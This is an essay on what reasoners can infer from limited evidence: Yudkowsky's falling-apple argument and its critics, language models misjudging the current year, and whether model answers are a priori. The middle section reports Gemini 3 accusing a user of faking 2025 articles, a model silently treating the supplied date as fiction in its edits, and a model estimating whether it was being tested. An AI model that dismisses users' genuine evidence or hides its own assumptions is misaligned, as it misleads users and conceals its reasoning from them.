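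Yudkowsky made his case with a story. On an Earth where the average person is as clever as someone with an IQ of 140 today, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second. After about seven weeks, people have recorded 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid of 512 by 256 cells. Physicists gradually work out that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. Two more grids arrive at ten-year intervals, and by the third, the physicists have a good theory of the senders' physics. The people in the story stand for an AI, and the senders, who live far more slowly, stand for us.

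One of Yudkowsky's reasons is that there are few simple laws. Only about two million programs are 20 bits or shorter, so a reasoner looking for a law that short could try them all. He thinks the physics of our universe is not very complicated in an absolute sense, and notes that Bernhard Riemann invented his geometries before Einstein had a use for them.

Yudkowsky also agreed with his critics that finite data can teach only a finite amount, but he thought the limit was generous. Nobody can expect one bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose that every hypothesis makes a definite prediction about the next bit, and let p be the total probability of those that predict a 1. With probability p the bit is a 1, which eliminates a share 1 − p. With probability 1 − p it is a 0, which eliminates a share p. The expected loss is

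p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p),

which is largest when p is 1/2, and is then one half. A lucky bit can do better. If p is 1% and the bit is a 1, it eliminates 99% of the probability, but the reasoner could expect to eliminate only about 2%.

Yudkowsky argued that people come nowhere near this limit, and that even Einstein did not. His story is weak evidence for that, because its characters have centuries of science behind them. Several readers objected that an AI with only a few frames would have no world of its own to compare them with. Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this objection, arguing that mathematicians who had never seen a three-dimensional object would still have invented vector spaces and projections, and so could have thought of the right hypothesis.

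### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky's standard for perfect use of evidence was Solomonoff's method of prediction, which works like this:

1. Choose a programming language and list every program that prints a string of bits.
2. Give each program a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so that a 30-bit program gets 2⁻³⁰.
3. When data arrive, discard every program whose output does not begin with those data.
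4. Rescale the remaining weights so that they add up to 1.
5. To find the probability that the next bit is a 1, add up the weights of the programs that print a 1 next.

Suppose the data are 0101010101 and only two programs fit them. The first is 20 bits long and prints 01 forever. The second is 30 bits long and prints 01 five times, then nothing but 1s. The first has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the second, so the method gives a probability of 1,024/1,025 that the next bit is a 0.

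Step 3 is deductive, because a program that prints something else cannot have produced the data. But both surviving programs fit the data perfectly, and the method ranks the first higher only because it is shorter. The next bit could still be a 1, so the method is a form of induction.

No computer can carry out the whole method, because some programs run forever without printing the next bit, and Turing's halting result means that no general procedure can identify them all. A reader of *That Alien Message* raised a different problem, that the universe might not follow computable rules. The reader added that such a universe would look, to beings who can only compute, like one with computable rules and some randomness.

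With no data, step 3 discards nothing, so the reasoner has only the weights from step 2, which depend partly on the choice of programming language. According to one commenter, Yudkowsky has put the complexity of the laws of physics at about 500 bits. A 500-bit program starts with a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹. Every other 500-bit program has the same weight, including those that describe nonexistent worlds. An ideal reasoner would therefore have general relativity on its list before it saw any webcam frames, but it would have no reason to pick it out.

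### Two apples side by side

In 2023 the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal replied to Yudkowsky in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* titotal grants that a superintelligence would find the mathematics easy and could learn a lot from the first few frames. If the apple turned slightly, markings would disappear at one edge and appear at the other, which would suggest a solid, three-dimensional object. Three frames could also show that the apple was accelerating.

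The reasoner could not tell from three frames whether the acceleration was constant, because a parabola can pass through any three heights at three different times. To test that, it would need a fourth frame or the time when the apple started to fall.

Getting from acceleration to gravity is harder. Newton's law says that all masses attract one another, but two apples that fall side by side speed up equally and do not visibly approach each other. titotal argues that to a reasoner who has never heard of the Earth, this looks like evidence against Newton. If each apple has a mass of 0.1 kg and their centres are half a metre apart, the force between them is

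F = Gm²/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1²) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Dividing the force by the apple's mass gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². The post gives less than a tenth of this, apparently because it leaves out the division. With the correct figure, each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, not 0.1, and two apples alone in empty space would meet after about 30 hours, not five days.

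The conclusion still holds after the correction. If the picture is a metre wide and has 1,920 pixels across, each pixel covers about half a millimetre, which is nearly 400,000 times as far as the apple moves in those ten seconds. A gentle breeze, at the post's estimate of 0.02 newtons, pushes an apple several billion times as hard as the other apple pulls it. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed very heavy balls, a delicate balance and a case to keep out draughts. A reader of Yudkowsky's story made the related point that learning what causes what requires comparisons, such as between a rock that someone drops and one that nobody drops.

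Other laws would produce the same video. For example, the ground might give everything the same downward acceleration, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. Their predictions differ from those of Newton's law, but only by a tiny amount over a one-metre fall.

| Rival hypothesis | What Newton's law predicts instead | Difference after one metre |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration is the same at every height | The apple speeds up slightly more as it nears the Earth | About 50 nanometres |
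| The camera is on an accelerating spaceship | Apples half a metre apart converge, because both fall towards the Earth's centre | About 80 nanometres |
| The ground attracts apples, but apples do not attract each other | The two apples also pull each other together | About 0.005 nanometres |

Newton's explanation also requires an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture. One commenter thought this natural, since any reasoner would suppose the world extended beyond the frame. Another argued that a force that weakens with the square of distance is an obvious guess in three-dimensional space. titotal agreed that this guess would be worth considering, but asked what in three frames showed that the force varied with distance at all.

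The spaceship supports Yudkowsky's argument more than the other rivals do, because Einstein began with a similar idea. Yudkowsky writes in *Einstein's Speed* (2008) that Einstein supposed nobody in a closed room should be able to tell whether the room was accelerating or the rest of the universe was. A reasoner who noticed that falling apples look the same on a planet and on a spaceship would have one of Einstein's main clues. But in Einstein's theory, mass also curves spacetime. A spaceship far from any mass has no such curvature. Near the Earth, the curvature shows up as the 80-nanometre convergence, which the webcam cannot detect.

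### Fifty million bits

A colour frame with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and 24 bits per pixel contains

1,920 × 1,080 × 24 = 49,766,400 bits.

That is about twelve times as much as one of the grids in Yudkowsky's story. If every bit halved the remaining probability, 21 pixels would be enough to single out a 500-bit theory, so the reasoner is not limited by the number of bits.

Yudkowsky gave two reasons why a reasoner may learn less than this from bits. A redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version, and a bit gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with across the worlds the reasoner thinks possible. titotal objects that both apply to the apple. A 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on is hardly more informative than one from a toy camera. Once a reasoner has worked out the apple's acceleration from 20 frames, it can largely predict the 21st.

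The rules of probability make the second problem precise. For two theories, Einstein's (E) and Newton's (N), and some frames D,

P(E | D) / P(N | D) = [P(E) / P(N)] × [P(D | E) / P(D | N)].

The last factor compares how probable each theory makes the frames. Both theories predict the same pixels as far as the apple's motion goes, so this factor is 1, even for a million frames. Watching the apple fall therefore doesn't change the odds the reasoner gives Einstein against Newton.

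The starting odds depend on which theory is simpler, and readers of *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* disagreed about that. One pointed out that Einstein's equations are very short if the reasoner already knows the geometry of curved spaces. titotal replied that Newton's are shorter and easier to compute, and that a programmer simulating a falling apple would use neither and give it a constant acceleration. The reader answered that this confused short programs with fast ones. The reader is right about Solomonoff's method, which ignores running time. titotal conceded that general relativity might count as simpler for someone who knew all the physics Einstein knew, but not for a reasoner with three pictures. The reader declined to defend the claim about three frames.

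Another commenter noted that a program has to print the actual pixels, so besides the laws of physics it must describe a planet, an apple and a camera, and specify where in that world the camera is. Like Lewis's gods, a reasoner with a complete description of a world still needs to find its own place in it. The commenter hadn't done the calculation, but thought the extra details would take many more bits than the laws, so the method might favour more complicated laws that were easier to connect with the picture. Someone else, who hadn't done the calculation either, guessed that everything would fit into a few megabytes, so a gigabyte of video might be enough.

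### What else is in the picture

The best defence of Yudkowsky is that a video shows much more than motion. One reader, Marcello, listed what an AI might learn from a falling rock, including the density of the air, the composition of the rock and the design of the camera. Another reader, Caledonian, objected that these inferences assume knowledge of planets, minerals and optics. Marcello answered that the AI could, in principle, try every possible body of background knowledge and keep whichever explained the video best, although no one has enough computing power for this. That is essentially Solomonoff's method, and it answers Caledonian well if the video contains evidence for the right background knowledge.

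Other readers suggested where such evidence might be. Apples need chemistry, which a purely Newtonian world might not support. Light also bends in water droplets, and shadows have soft edges, so a reasoner might infer the theory of electromagnetism from how light behaves at the apple's skin, and then infer relativity from that theory. This route seems more promising than the fall itself, because electromagnetism led Einstein to relativity. But a webcam records only three numbers for each point, for red, green and blue. Very different mixtures of wavelengths can give the same three numbers, so the recording loses much of the information about the light. Nobody in these discussions worked out whether enough remains for these inferences.

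titotal's post includes a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and asks readers how a superintelligence might get general relativity from them. It later reveals that both are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. A reasoner who looked at them and became confident of either theory as the law behind the pictures would have been wrong.

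Some readers replied that a reasoner could still ask what kind of universe would contain someone who would draw an apple and show it to an AI, and that the artist had copied the shapes from real plants. This reply concerns the laws of the world that contains the computer, rather than the laws of the scene. A drawing can be evidence about its maker's world, just as a list of theorems can. But artists can draw things that break the laws of physics, so the reasoner would also need to know how faithful the drawing was.

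### Inventing a theory and having grounds for it

Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the superintelligence would give Newton's law of gravity a high probability after three frames, and general relativity a fairly high one after a single frame each of an apple and some grass. Yudkowsky wrote only that it would be considering general relativity. In *Changing the Definition of Science*, from the same month, he described the reasoning as follows:

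1. Observe that the apple's position changes with the square of the time.
2. Invent calculus and generalise Newton's laws.
3. Notice that these laws involve action at a distance, and look for explanations in which influences act more locally.
4. Try theories with a maximum speed.
5. Consider that general relativity might be worth testing.

Only the first step relies on the video. Calculus is mathematics, and generalising from one apple to all masses is induction. The third and fourth steps depend on a preference for local explanations, and the fall provides no evidence for that preference. Einstein got his maximum speed from the equations of electromagnetism, which physicists had based on many experiments.

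A reasoner can invent a theory without evidence. As titotal says, a monkey with a typewriter could produce Newton's equations. If the claim is only that general relativity would be somewhere on the superintelligence's list of theories, it is easy to accept, but it does little to show what anyone can learn from an apple.

Yudkowsky can't easily settle for that weak claim, given his own account of evidence. In *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), he argued that picking the right answer from 100 million possibilities takes about 27 bits of evidence, even if the answer arrives as a hunch. A test with a one-in-a-million chance of passing each wrong answer would still leave about a hundred of them. He concluded that when Einstein first thought of the right equations, Einstein probably already had enough evidence to be nearly certain of them. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence would need almost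 as much relevant evidence to single out general relativity as to believe it. Considering a trillion theories at once would reduce the evidence it needed by only about 40 of the 500 bits.

The economist Robin Hanson replied that most theorists who think they have the right theory are wrong, so Einstein may have been lucky. Yudkowsky later answered that there are too many possible theories for luck to explain several successes in a row. He also warned that people remember those who reasoned their way to the truth first, and that armchair reasoning has often failed. Eddington's argument for 136 is an example of such a failure.

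*Einstein's Speed* describes Einstein's achievement as induction from other laws. He studied the laws physicists had already found, learned what laws of nature tend to be like, and used this to predict the form of a new one. He hardly needed data on gravity itself, and used the orbit of Mercury mainly as a check. But a reasoner that has seen only three frames of an apple has no other laws to learn from.

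## A language model asked what year it is

A reasoner with three webcam frames has plenty of mathematics but almost no information about the world. A large language model has far more information, because its developers train it on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Yet in November 2025, one of the most capable models of the time got the year wrong and would not accept correction.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 the day before its release on 18 November 2025. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* (2025), the model kept answering that it was still 2024. In Karpathy's account, quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, he showed it articles and images from 2025, and it replied that they were all fake and that he was using generative AI to trick it. It argued that real Wikipedia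 entries were machine-generated and cited tiny details in Google's image results as evidence. Karpathy then realised that he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once he turned it on, the model searched the internet and replied that he had been right.

Karpathy thought Google might have given him an earlier version with an out-of-date system prompt, the text that a developer puts before the user's first message. But Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that other users described similar arguments with language models, for example about who held political office.

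Giving the model the date did not always help. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked the released version of Gemini 3 to edit an issue. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025. In its written reasoning, the model treated that date as being in the future and the newsletter as fiction. It then returned its edits without mentioning either assumption.

Search results did not always help either. In February 2026 a user asked Gemini who led the US Department of War. Gemini had the date in its prompt and current news reports from its search tool, and it answered correctly. But its reasoning described the reports as looking like satire or an alternate reality. When the user asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, the model considered whether the question called for predictions or fiction.

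### What training fixes

Training sets a model's weights, which then stay the same while it answers. The model uses these weights and the input, but no clock, to calculate a probability for every possible next word. Suppose a company runs the same weights in March 2026 and again in March 2028, and the whole input both times is "What year is it?" The probabilities will be the same. If the model almost always answers 2026, it will almost always be right in 2026 and wrong in 2028.

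The training text contains many dates, but dated facts do not entail what year it is now. Researchers have trained twelve small models, each on text ending in a different year from 2013 to 2024. All twelve could run on one computer on the same afternoon, each with its weights unchanged since training finished.

A language model can use its weights to deduce the earliest possible date for the present, but not the latest. If the training text includes a genuine report of something that happened in December 2024, the model is running in December 2024 or later, because nobody can train a model on a report that does not exist yet.

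Models often give a year close to that earliest date because they have learned to continue text written before the training cutoff. In that text, "this year" and "the current president" refer to the time of writing, so a model will tend to write as if it were still then.

### The year implied by verb tense

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University measured this tendency in two ways in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026). Their first test uses verb tense instead of asking for the date. A model receives the words "In 1960 there" and has to predict the next word, which should be "was" or "were" if 1960 is in the past. For a year in the present or future, it should be "is", "are" or "will". The experimenters went through the years in order and took the model's implied current year to be the first one for which the present and future forms were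 together more probable than the past forms.

The test covered 13 base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet to answer questions. On average, the implied year was 0.85 years from the training cutoff. It matched the cutoff year for four models, was one year off for seven and was two years off for two. The implied year was too early for eight of the nine models that missed and too late for the other.

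An older method, by Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), was off by 2.71 years on average for the same models. It measures how well a model predicts successive versions of the same documents. The version the model predicts best should date from about when its training text ends.

The implied year seems to come from simple statistics of the training text. The institute Ai2 trained its OLMo 2 models in two stages and publishes the data. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often phrases such as "In 2019 there" came before each verb form in samples from each stage. The counts alone implied that the current year was 2020 in the first stage and 2024 in the second. Between the stages, the year implied by the smaller OLMo 2 model moved from 2021 to 2023, and the year implied by the larger one moved from 2022 to 2024.

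The second test is a direct question about the current year, worded ten different ways. The smaller OLMo 2 model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, before fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good responses. After fine-tuning, both OLMo 2 models answered 2023 every time.

To find out why, the experimenters changed the examples. When they removed every example containing a number of 1,000 or more, which removed every recent year, the fine-tuned model consistently answered 2021. When they added 200 to every four-digit number in the examples, it answered 2223. A model that gives the same year every time may therefore be repeating a year from its fine-tuning examples, so its consistency is not evidence that the year is right.

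The experimenters also tried to recover the year from the model's knowledge of events, by asking for the most recent instance of 18 recurring things, such as the host city of the last Summer Olympics. The base models gave an answer that was current at the cutoff for only 4% of prompts, and one that was correct earlier for 81%. So the models probably don't work out the year from the latest events in their training text. *The Other Mind* (2025) found that models form a reference point in time without being asked for one. Their judgements of how far other years are from it follow the Weber–Fechner law, under which perceived differences shrink in proportion as the quantities grow.

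### Attempts to change the year

Telling the model the date corrects the year it states more reliably than the year its verbs imply. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller OLMo 2 model with a system prompt that gave the year as 2023, then replaced 2023 with each year from 1900 to 2250. The model's stated year matched the prompt for 94.6% of these 351 years, but the year implied by its verbs matched for only six (1.7%). The implied year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so some of those six matches were probably coincidences.

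They also tried changing the model's weights. They fine-tuned eight versions on examples with shifted years, one version per target year. Separately, they edited weights directly with two methods, one aimed at the stated year and the other at the link between years and verb tenses. The table gives the results for four of the targets, with the stated year first and the year implied by verb tense second.

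| Target year | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit aimed at the stated year | Edit aimed at verb tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988, 2020 | 1988, 2023 | 2023, 1988 |
| 2017 | 2017, 2020 | 2017, 2022 | 2022, 2017 |
| 2041 | 2041, 2040 | 2041, 2020 | 2023, 2041 |
| 2223 | 2223, 2022 | 2223, 2020 | 2022, 2223 |

Fine-tuning brought the stated year to within a year of each of the eight targets, but the implied year matched the target exactly only for 2029. Each direct edit changed the measure it targeted and left the other almost unchanged.

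An experiment on the network's internal activity suggests why. The experimenters found a single component, at the point where the model processes the year in the prompt, that controls the tense of the next verb. When they replaced it with the same component from a prompt about another year, the tense usually changed to match. They found no such consistent location for the answers to the direct question. The verb tense and the direct answer therefore seem to come from different parts of the calculation, and changing one does not change the other.

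Larger models sometimes did better. The largest Qwen 3.5 model in the study, with 27 billion weights, stated the year given in the prompt every time, and its implied year matched that year in 53.3% of cases. The match rate for every other model was below 40%. The leading models of 2026 are much larger than any of these, so the results may not carry over to them.

The verb test also measures habits of wording more than considered judgement. People often write the previous year on forms in early January, even though they know what year it is. A model might likewise default to the wrong tense but still use the date in its prompt correctly when it reasons step by step.

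A prompt can add information but cannot remove what the model learned in training. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) gives the example of asking a model to say, as if it were 2019, when the Tokyo Olympics will take place. The right answer is 2020, the year planned at the time, but a model may answer 2021 because its training text covers the postponement.

### Models that misstate their own cutoff

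A model could try to estimate the present date from its training cutoff, but many models are wrong about their cutoff too. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used a language model to draw about 8,400 candidate questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025. They checked these by hand and kept 1,713 that nobody could reliably have answered before the event. A typical question is who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They put the questions to several dozen models and looked for the dates after which the answers became much worse.

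| Model | Cutoff according to the developer | Cutoff according to the model | Dates when answers became worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

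GPT-4o was right, but the other three gave dates that were too early, in one case by almost three years. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained gpt-oss-120b to be very cautious about what it claims to know. The model may instead have copied the date. September 2021 was the cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and people posted many of ChatGPT's answers online. Later models may have learned from those posts to say "September 2021" when someone asks about their cutoff.

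The measured dates are uncertain as well. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 has two dates because its developer trained it in stages. But 13 models from nine companies show a drop in February 2023. So many companies are unlikely to have changed their training data at the same point, so the drop may come partly from the questions or from the text available to all of them. Refusals also complicate the measurement. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the questions about events after December 2024, and a developer can train a model to decline such questions even if its training text covers the events.

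A model may not have a single correct cutoff date. Cheng and colleagues define an effective cutoff separately for each source or topic in the training data. A model can be trained on recent news but an old copy of an encyclopedia, because collections of web pages contain many outdated versions of it. According to Ai2's summary of their work, the effective cutoff is often much older than the one the developer claims.

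### Estimating the date from the cutoff

A model that reasons well can use even a rough cutoff, because the present must be later than the cutoff by at least the time it takes to release a model. That delay varies. Claude Opus 5 has a cutoff of May 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and the programmer Simon Willison was quoting its system prompt by 9 August, so the delay was about three months at most. It was about five months for Claude Fable 5, whose cutoff is January 2026, and about 13 months for gpt-oss-120b, going by OpenAI's stated cutoff.

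People also keep using models long after their release. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* still listed Claude Opus 3 in mid-2026, almost three years after that model's training cutoff of August 2023.

Suppose a model has no information about the date except its training, and the latest events it can describe in detail are from the end of 2024. With made-up but plausible numbers, it could reason as follows:

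1. **The cutoff.** People go on writing about events for years, so the last few months before a cutoff are thinly covered, and the true cutoff may be later than it seems. The model gives a 70% chance to a cutoff at the end of 2024 and a 30% chance to one in the middle of 2025.
2. **The delay before release.** This is half a year with a probability of 60%, and a full year with a probability of 40%.
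3. **The time since release.** Of all the conversations that people have with a model, 40% take place in the first half-year after release, 30% in the second, 20% in the third and 10% in the fourth.
4. **The result.** The model treats the three quantities as independent. It multiplies the probabilities for each combination, then adds up the combinations that lead to the same year.

For example, it can be 2025 only if the cutoff was at the end of 2024, the delay was half a year, and this is the first half-year of use. The probability of that is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17%. The other combinations give the rest of the table.

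| Present year | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2024 or earlier | 0% |
| 2025 | 17% |
| 2026 | 58% |
| 2027 | 24% |
| 2028 | 1% |

The best single answer is 2026, more than a year after the latest events the model can describe in detail, and 2024 has zero probability. If Gemini 3's training text also ended around the end of 2024, this reasoning would have ruled out the year Gemini 3 defended when Karpathy disputed it.

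The percentages depend on the inputs. If the cutoff is certainly the end of 2024 and the delay is always half a year, the probability of 2025 rises to 40% and that of 2026 falls to 50%. The table also gives 2029 a probability of zero, which is too low. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run them decades later, so a careful reasoner would assign a small probability to much later years.

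Only the arithmetic in the fourth step is deduction, and all three inputs are empirical. The model infers its cutoff from its training text. It can learn the usual delay and period of use only from what people have written about earlier models, and companies may have changed their practices since. The calculation also needs a different kind of premise, that the present conversation is equally likely to be any of the conversations people have with the model. This premise applies Elga's indifference rule to times, and it faces Weatherson's objection that the model has no good basis for assigning such probabilities.

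An estimate of the date also helps a model judge how much to rely on its other information. If two years have passed since the cutoff, Alaska almost certainly still has the same capital, but it may have a new governor.

### Every prompt is an observation

A model in use always has an input as well as its weights, and the input depends on how the world is and often includes the date. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's website and mobile apps give Claude the current date in a system prompt at the start of every conversation. The company does not add these prompts when programmers send text to the model through their own software, so in that case the model has the date only if the programmer includes it.

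A prompt can supply recent history too. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, tells the model that the company suspended access to two other models in June because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. It adds that these events came after the training cutoff, so Claude "knows about them only from this notice". The model can also infer that, if the notice is accurate, the date is 1 July 2026 or later.

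A prompt without a date can still be evidence about the date. If a user asks how to repair a phone that the training text never mentions, the phone probably came out after the cutoff. Even the bare question "What year is it?" is an observation, like the theorem prover's list of problems, but it reveals little about the date because people ask it every year.

Gemini 3 therefore had plenty of observations during its argument with Karpathy. The weight it should have given them depends on how often people show a model convincing fakes. Suppose the model began with 90% confidence in 2024 and 10% in 2025, and that a user is a hundred times as likely to produce such articles if it is 2025 as to fake them if it is 2024. The odds were 9 to 1 against 2025, and the articles change them to 100 to 9 in favour, a probability of about 92%.

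But if fakes are as common as real articles, the odds do not change. A model trained on many invented scenarios might assume something close to this, and could then reject one article after another without contradicting itself. Search results should be harder to dismiss, because a user cannot easily fake them. That may be why the search tool persuaded Gemini 3 when Karpathy's articles had not. However, the examples from 2026 show that a model can doubt search results too.

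A model can likewise only estimate from its input whether a conversation is a test, because developers can run the same weights in tests and in ordinary use. In November 2025, during a casual coding task, Gemini 3 gave Blair estimates of the probability that it was being evaluated, ranging from 10% to 65%.

Some models also get the date wrong when they could easily look it up. In *When asking cursor to add the current date to documents* (2025), a programmer reports asking the coding tool Cursor on 7 October to insert the current date. Cursor wrote 27 January 2025 in several files, although the computer's clock would have given the right date.

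Other models have the right date but reason badly from it. Futurism's *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (2026) reports that in January 2026, Google's search summaries said that 2027 was two years away and that next year was 2028. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also denied at first that 2027 was next year, then corrected themselves. Claude correctly gave the date as 15 January 2026 in the same reply, so its mistake came from its reasoning rather than a missing premise.

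## Whether a trained model's answers are a priori

A language model can be wrong about the date and still answer many other questions without looking anything up. Suppose someone turns off a model's search tool and all its other tools, then asks it to name the capital of France and to prove that any five consecutive whole numbers add up to a multiple of five. The model answers "Paris". For the proof, it calls the smallest number n and writes

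n + (n + 1) + (n + 2) + (n + 3) + (n + 4) = 5n + 10 = 5(n + 2).

When a trained model proves a theorem and names the capital of France, its only input since training has been the questions. A person who worked out the proof would ordinarily know the theorem a priori, but people know the capital of France only a posteriori. The model acquired its ability to give both answers from the same training text.

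Philosophers dispute whether language models believe or know anything. Before taking up that dispute, we can ask what grounds a model would have for its beliefs, if it had any.

### Needing experience to answer at all

The simplest view is that both answers are a posteriori. Before training, the weights are random numbers and the model produces gibberish. The training text is an observation, and without it the model could neither name Paris nor prove anything.

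This argument is flawed because it would also rule out a priori knowledge in people, since nobody learns algebra without seeing or hearing some. In the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant conceded that all our knowledge begins with experience but denied that it all arises from experience.

The argument works better against a model that only recites. Many textbooks contain proofs like the one about five numbers, and a model might reproduce one without following it. To test for this, an experimenter could ask for a proof that any four consecutive numbers add up to a multiple of four. A model that did the algebra would get 4n + 6, which is never a multiple of four, but a model that had learned only the pattern of words might supply a proof anyway.

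### Abilities and evidence

On a more common view, experience makes a belief a posteriori only if it helps to justify the belief. Schechter, in *The Theoretical Significance of the A Priori/A Posteriori Distinction*, explains the usual distinction between the enabling and evidential roles of experience. Experience can enable knowledge by supplying concepts, such as those of colours, or in other ways. For example, a chalkboard helps a mathematician work through a long proof, but it is not evidence for the conclusion. On Laurence BonJour's similar definition, which Casullo quotes in *Articulating the A Priori–A Posteriori Distinction*, a belief is justified a priori if the believer has a reason to think it true that "does not depend on any positive appeal to experience", or on any other perception-like contact with contingent features of the world.

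By this standard, the model's proof can be a priori, but its answer "Paris" cannot. The line of algebra is the reason to accept the theorem, and the training text only gave the model the ability to write it. The answer "Paris" depends on people having written that Paris is the capital, which they or their sources had to find out.

Long proofs raise a difficulty for this view, because whoever writes line 40 relies on having proved line 3. Duede and Davey set out the philosopher Tyler Burge's answer in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma infers the theorem from the reasoning she remembers, not from a premise that her memory is reliable. She does not need to test her memory first, though she would lose her right to rely on the lemma if she found out that she had misremembered it. Burge says the same about reading one's own notes.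 A language model has its earlier lines in its input as it writes the next one, so his argument would seem to cover the model as well.

Memory preserves a person's grounds for a belief but does not change whether they are a priori or empirical. Burge holds that if a pupil learns the capital of France from a teacher and later forgets being taught it, the pupil's knowledge still rests on the teacher's testimony. Similarly, a model may answer "Paris" without any record of who wrote it, but that does not make the answer a priori.

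Burge also argued that people are entitled to accept what someone presents as true if they understand it and have no reason to doubt it, even without evidence that the speaker is reliable. Whether they then know it a priori depends partly on the speaker's grounds. Someone who hears a theorem from a person who proved it can know it a priori, but someone who hears the capital of France cannot, because somebody earlier in the chain had to learn it from experience. On this account, even a model that recited the theorem's proof might have a priori grounds for believing it. However, nobody tells a model anything during training, which adjusts the weights to predict the next word, whether that word comes from a textbook, a novel or a joke.

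### Crimson things and red books

Timothy Williamson accepts that we can distinguish a priori from a posteriori knowledge but thinks the difference is not important. In a 2007 book he described someone who learned "inch" and "centimetre" separately, by judging lengths by sight. When asked whether two marks nine inches apart would be at least nineteen centimetres apart, she pictures the marks and correctly says yes. She doesn't recall any measurements, so experience is not her evidence. But experience did more than give her the two concepts, because someone could understand both words and still judge lengths too badly to know the answer.

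Williamson's *How Deep is the Distinction between A Priori and A Posteriori Knowledge?* (2013) argues that experience can play the same intermediate role in clear cases of both kinds of knowledge. The example is a man called Norman, who considers two sentences:

1. All crimson things are red.
2. All recent volumes of *Who's Who* are red.

Norman has learned from samples to recognise crimson things, red things and recent volumes of *Who's Who*, a British biographical directory. He pictures something crimson, judges that it is red, and concludes that crimson things are red. He does the same with a recent volume and concludes that recent volumes are red. Philosophers would call only his knowledge about crimson a priori, although he reached both conclusions in almost exactly the same way.

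In *Is the A Priori/A Posteriori Distinction Superficial?*, Williamson (2024) extends the argument to proofs. A mathematician writes out a long proof late at night and checks it the next morning. She recognises each use of modus ponens (inferring "C" from "if A, then C" and "A") by its pattern on the page, much as a chess grandmaster recognises a position. She developed this skill through sense perception. If she learned that she had been hallucinating for half of the check, she would no longer know that the proof was valid. Checking the proof in her head would require the same skills, applied to imagined symbols. Williamson adds that evolution is unlikely to have produced a special faculty for a priori knowledge, because knowing formal logic or philosophy does little to help anyone survive and reproduce.

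This argument seems to fit a language model even better than it fits Norman. All the model's weights come from a single kind of training, and it produces both "Paris" and "5(n + 2)" by the same kind of calculation. If similar processes meant no important difference in grounds, the distinction would matter very little for models.

### If the training was a dream

Schechter replies that beliefs formed by similar processes can have different justifications. Suppose Norman gets strong but misleading evidence that his training with the word "crimson" was a dream. He might doubt that other people use the word as he does, but he would still know that crimson things are red. If he got the same evidence about his training with *Who's Who*, he would have no reason left to think that the real books are red. So experience helps to justify his belief about the books but not his belief about crimson. Schechter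 offers this as a rough test, since evidence can undermine a belief in other ways.

We can apply the test to the model. If it learned that vandals had falsified every statement about France in its training text, it would have no grounds left for answering "Paris". If it learned that they had falsified every statement about sums of consecutive numbers, it could still work through the algebra and reach the same result. But if it learned that they had tampered with all the algebra in the text, it would have reason to doubt every step of its proof, like a mathematician who hears that someone has drugged her. This shows how much of the model's skill depends on its training text, but not that the text was its evidence for the theorem.

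Wright (2023), in *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori*, finds the difference in the step from one example to all of them. One imagined volume supports a conclusion about every recent volume only if the publishers always use the same colour, and Norman would have to investigate to be sure of that. But someone who imagines turning a square by 45 degrees, so that it stands on one corner, can see that all squares are diamonds. Cutting out more paper squares to confirm this would be foolish. The model's proof is like the square example because n stands for any whole number, so trying more numbers would add nothing.

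David Chalmers thinks that Williamson's case about lengths leaves out what the woman means by "centimetre", which he considers crucial. If she means whatever people around her call a centimetre, her judgement depends on evidence about how they use the word, so it is a posteriori. If she means a certain length that she can picture, experience may have given her the concept without justifying her judgement, which may then be a priori.

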